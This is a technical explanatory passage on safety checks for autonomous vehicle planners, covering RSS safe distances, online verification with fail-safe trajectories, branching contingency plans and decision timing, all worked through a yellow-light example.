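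For example, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The minimum distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 metres, or about 25.7 metres. If the rear car gets too close, RSS requires it to respond, normally by braking, until the distance is safe again.

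RSS also has rules for cutting in, hidden traffic and junctions. A driver may rely on the right of way only when others yield it. A car with priority must still avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

At the yellow light, RSS allows braking at 5 metres per second squared, because the driver behind should have left room for a harder stop. If that driver is already too close and hits the car, they are at fault, but RSS doesn't make the collision less likely. RSS may also allow the car to enter the junction, since the cross traffic doesn't yet have priority. But with the same settings, accelerating to 20 metres per second requires about 65 metres of clear road before any stationary queue. RSS therefore rules out accelerating if the road beyond the junction is blocked, and otherwise leaves the choice to traffic law and the planner.

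The main argument for RSS is a proof that nobody collides if everyone follows its rules and the assumed limits hold. The minimum distance RSS requires depends heavily on its settings. If the rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the distance falls from 25.7 to 15 metres. If the rear car takes a second to respond instead of half a second, the distance rises from 25.7 to 38 metres. Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, count 40 parameters in RSS and say this makes it hard to apply generally.

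IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard they might brake or how long they might take to respond. It doesn't require RSS or set numerical values for these assumptions, so two companies can follow it and use different safe distances. It does give regulators a common list of questions to ask.

Even with good settings, the car may measure the other vehicle's speed wrongly. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) combines RSS with a limit on the probability that the true safe distance is larger than the one the car keeps. In the example above, suppose the estimate of the front car's speed has a standard error of 1 metre per second. Allowing for a speed two standard errors lower raises the distance from 25.7 to 29.2 metres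 and leaves about a 2% chance that it is too short. In a simulated highway merge, the team could trade safety against performance by changing the limit.

### Always having a way out

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that checks each plan just before the car carries it out. The check is meant to ensure "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. In recorded urban scenes, the check kept the car to safe trajectories even when the planner had no information about other road users.

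In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021), the ordinary planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will probably do. A check then works out every place they could legally reach and finds the last moment at which the car could still safely leave the proposed trajectory. From that moment it plans a fail-safe trajectory, usually by braking. If braking won't work, it tries swerving, but accelerating isn't one of its standard options.

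The car follows the proposed trajectory only if the check finds a valid fail-safe trajectory. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe part. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, so every later plan is either newly checked or a continuation of one that passed.

Mustafa and colleagues object that such a fallback may ensure safety only up to its planning horizon. Pek and Althoff try to solve this by ending each fail-safe trajectory in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. For example, the car might stop in a suitable place, or stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle brakes hard. Their distance formula resembles the one in RSS but doesn't assume that the car accelerates while reacting.

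At the yellow light, a check for legal safety can miss collisions that another driver would be blamed for. A driver who hits the braking car from behind has broken the safe-distance rule, and one who hits the accelerating car from the side has probably run a red light. The check allows for someone who is visibly breaking the rules, but not for everyone who might. It could therefore accept both manoeuvres, as long as the accelerating car would clear the junction in time and have somewhere safe to stop. If the check includes the speed limit, it would probably reject accelerating to 20 metres per second. In either case, the 0.5% and the 0.1% don't affect the result.

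Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because it relies on other road users following common-sense rules, which they may break. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, since it concerns who causes a crash and assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle that comes into view.

The check was tested in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, a deliberately bad planner produced random speeds and swerves while a foam car stood in the lane. The check let the BMW accelerate to about 10 metres per second, then stopped it just before the foam car. In others, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that had cut in and braked, and around a pedestrian dummy. The three checks took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

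### Does a worst-case rule freeze the car?

Some checks require the car to avoid every place that other road users could reach. These areas grow quickly the further ahead the software looks, and Taş and colleagues object that a car avoiding all of them would soon have nowhere to go.

Pek and Althoff's method reduces the problem by requiring only the fallback to be safe against everything others may legally do. The main plan can rely on the likely outcome as long as the car still has a safe fallback. According to Althoff, as reported in Tech Briefs, simulations based on drives through Munich showed no loss of driving performance. Pek (2020) also reports in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* that passengers in user studies of an adaptive cruise control system seemed to feel safer and more comfortable with the check.

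Pek and Althoff also recorded four human-driven trips in afternoon traffic near Munich and checked the driver's inputs afterwards. On the trip with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.36%) passed. They examined the other 101 by hand.

| Reason the check failed | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
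| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Software lacked the right-of-way rule | 33 |
| Calculation failed to find a solution | 14 |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 |

The first three reasons were justified and the last three were not. Several failures could come from one event. For example, all seven in the last row came from a single vehicle entering a car park. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

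This is good evidence that the check wouldn't constantly interrupt ordinary driving. It is weaker evidence about junctions, because the driver had the right of way on most of the route. A car that has to find a gap in traffic that has priority is much more likely to freeze. The missing right-of-way rule, which caused a third of the failures, would also matter more at junctions.

Adding probabilities back can also reduce freezing. In simulations by Mustafa and colleagues, a planner whose single trajectory had to be safe against every predicted behaviour never overtook. They solved this by letting the plan branch.

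### Plans that branch

A contingency plan has one beginning and several endings. The car commits only to the beginning, then follows the ending that fits what others do. Mustafa and colleagues choose the plan with the lowest total cost:

$$J = J_{\text{shared}} + \sum_j p_j J_j$$

The shared part of the plan must stay within the risk limit whatever the other drivers do. Each ending $j$ must stay within the limit only for the behaviour it is meant for, and the planner weights its cost $J_j$ by the probability $p_j$ of that behaviour. After each observation, the planner raises the probability of the behaviours that best fit what was observed.

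The team tested this 100 times at a simulated T-junction without traffic rules, where two vehicles might turn or give way. The plan covered the next five seconds, and its first 2.4 seconds were shared.

| Planner | Distance covered | Highest acceleration | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with branches | 91.3 m | 2.9 m/s² | 0% |
| One plan for every prediction | 83.2 m | 1.2 m/s² | 0% |
| One plan for the likeliest prediction | 96.6 m | 1.4 m/s² | 3.94% |

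The branching planner covered about 10% more distance than the most cautious one without a collision, but it sometimes braked harder and stopped closer to the other vehicles. The paper doesn't explain how 100 runs can give a collision rate of 3.94%, so the figure may count something other than runs.

Branching works only if the car gets the information it needs to choose a branch before the branches separate. In tests, making the plan branch earlier raised the highest predicted risk, because the planner overestimated how soon it could infer what other road users intended.

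Once the light turns yellow, the car has hardly any time to learn more before it must decide. If it holds its speed for another half second after its reaction time, the braking needed to stop at the line rises from 5 to 7.5 metres per second squared, and the acceleration needed to clear the junction before red rises from 1.6 to 2.5. Braking gently during that half second makes it easier to stop but harder to clear the junction in time. A branching plan is therefore most useful before the light changes, when the car can still choose a speed that suits both outcomes.

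Taş and colleagues use a similar method, but they also require the car to be able to make an emergency stop with an acceptably low chance of failure. They tested it in a real car at a T-junction where the car had priority. A human driver approached from the side too fast to give way comfortably, then braked at the last moment. The automated car slowed enough to stop before the junction and sped up again once the other driver's intention was clear. The other car sent its position and speed by radio, which kept sensor errors out of the test. The planner handled only two manoeuvres at a time.

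### When is it worth waiting?

Lefèvre and colleagues calculate whether an emergency braking system should act now or wait for another observation. The value of waiting is the expected cost of deciding now minus the expected cost of deciding with the new information:

$$V = \min_a E[c(a)] - E\left[\min_a E[c(a) \mid z]\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action, $c$ is its cost and $z$ is the next observation.

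Suppose there is a 35% chance that another driver will run a stop sign, and the penalty is 1 for a missed collision and 0.43 for a false alarm. Braking now has an expected penalty of 0.65 × 0.43, or about 0.28, compared with 0.35 for doing nothing. In a fifth of a second, the probability is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. At 10%, the system would do nothing, with an expected penalty of 0.10. At 60%, it would brake, with an expected penalty of 0.17. Waiting therefore has an average expected penalty of about 0.14, half that of braking now.

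The system waits for more information only if that information would be useful and the delay wouldn't reduce its chance of avoiding the collision. Uber's one-second delay had no such condition, and in Tempe it used up the time the car needed to brake.

The simulations included 250 encounters in which a driver ran a stop sign and 300 in which the driver stopped. The option to wait reduced false alarms from 6.5% to 3.9% of the harmless encounters, and the system avoided 81.2% of the collisions with or without it. The system postponed 36% of its decisions about four seconds before impact but none between two and three seconds before, even though more information would have helped.

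The test for whether a collision is still avoidable is cautious because it compares the time to collision with the time the car needs to stop, and a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed. The yellow-light car is two seconds from the line and would take about 2.5 seconds to stop with this system, so under the rule it must decide immediately, even though it could stop in 22 metres and the line is 30 metres away.

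A less cautious test would let the car wait longer before braking, but the car would then have to brake harder, which could raise the risk from the driver behind. The formula doesn't penalize harder braking until the collision becomes unavoidable. Lefèvre and colleagues planned to add a penalty for it.

### Checking a learned planner

Designers can let a neural network propose trajectories and use explicit rules to decide which ones the car may follow. Waymo's onboard verification layer, which the company described in 2025 and 2026, and the filter in the 2026 KAIST planner both apply such rules.

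A check can reject a trajectory or only lower its score. The KAIST filter applies a penalty, so in principle the car could still choose a penalized trajectory if its score were high enough. Rejecting trajectories outright sets a firmer limit, but the car must then always have an alternative.

Pek and Althoff's experiment with a random planner shows the main advantage, which is that engineers can replace or retrain the neural network without proving anything about it, because the safety argument rests on the check. But that argument depends on the accuracy of the check's information. If the check uses the same detections as the neural network, both will miss the same hidden motorbike. Waymo's layer, whatever it checked, also didn't prevent its cars from entering closed freeway lanes.

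A plan can pass the check and still be a poor choice. At the yellow light, a neural network trained on impatient drivers might propose accelerating whenever the rules allow it. The check would remove the illegal plans and leave the car with the fastest legal one.

### When no option passes

A risk limit doesn't rank the options when all of them exceed it. A 0.05% limit on collision probability rules out both braking and accelerating for the yellow-light car, but the car can't avoid choosing, because keeping its speed is also a choice.

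Designers have to decide in advance what happens then. The planner by Mustafa and colleagues uses the lowest-risk trajectory that the car can physically drive. It had to do this at the T-junction when the branches separated after two seconds or less. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues has a similar fallback. Both planners return to choosing the lowest predicted risk in the most dangerous situations, where an error in the estimates can do the most harm.

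The remedy in Baker and colleagues' application is an emergency stop, which avoids comparing the risks of stopping and accelerating. They suggest designing the stop so that the car is stationary if a collision happens. A car that stops in a live lane and gets hit would meet that condition, so the stop also needs a rule about where the car may come to rest.

In Pek and Althoff's method, the car can always fall back on an earlier plan that passed the safety check, as long as their assumptions hold. If another road user breaks the traffic rules in an unexpected way, that plan may also lead to a collision. The car then needs a further rule for reducing the harm, and Uber's software had no such rule in 2018.
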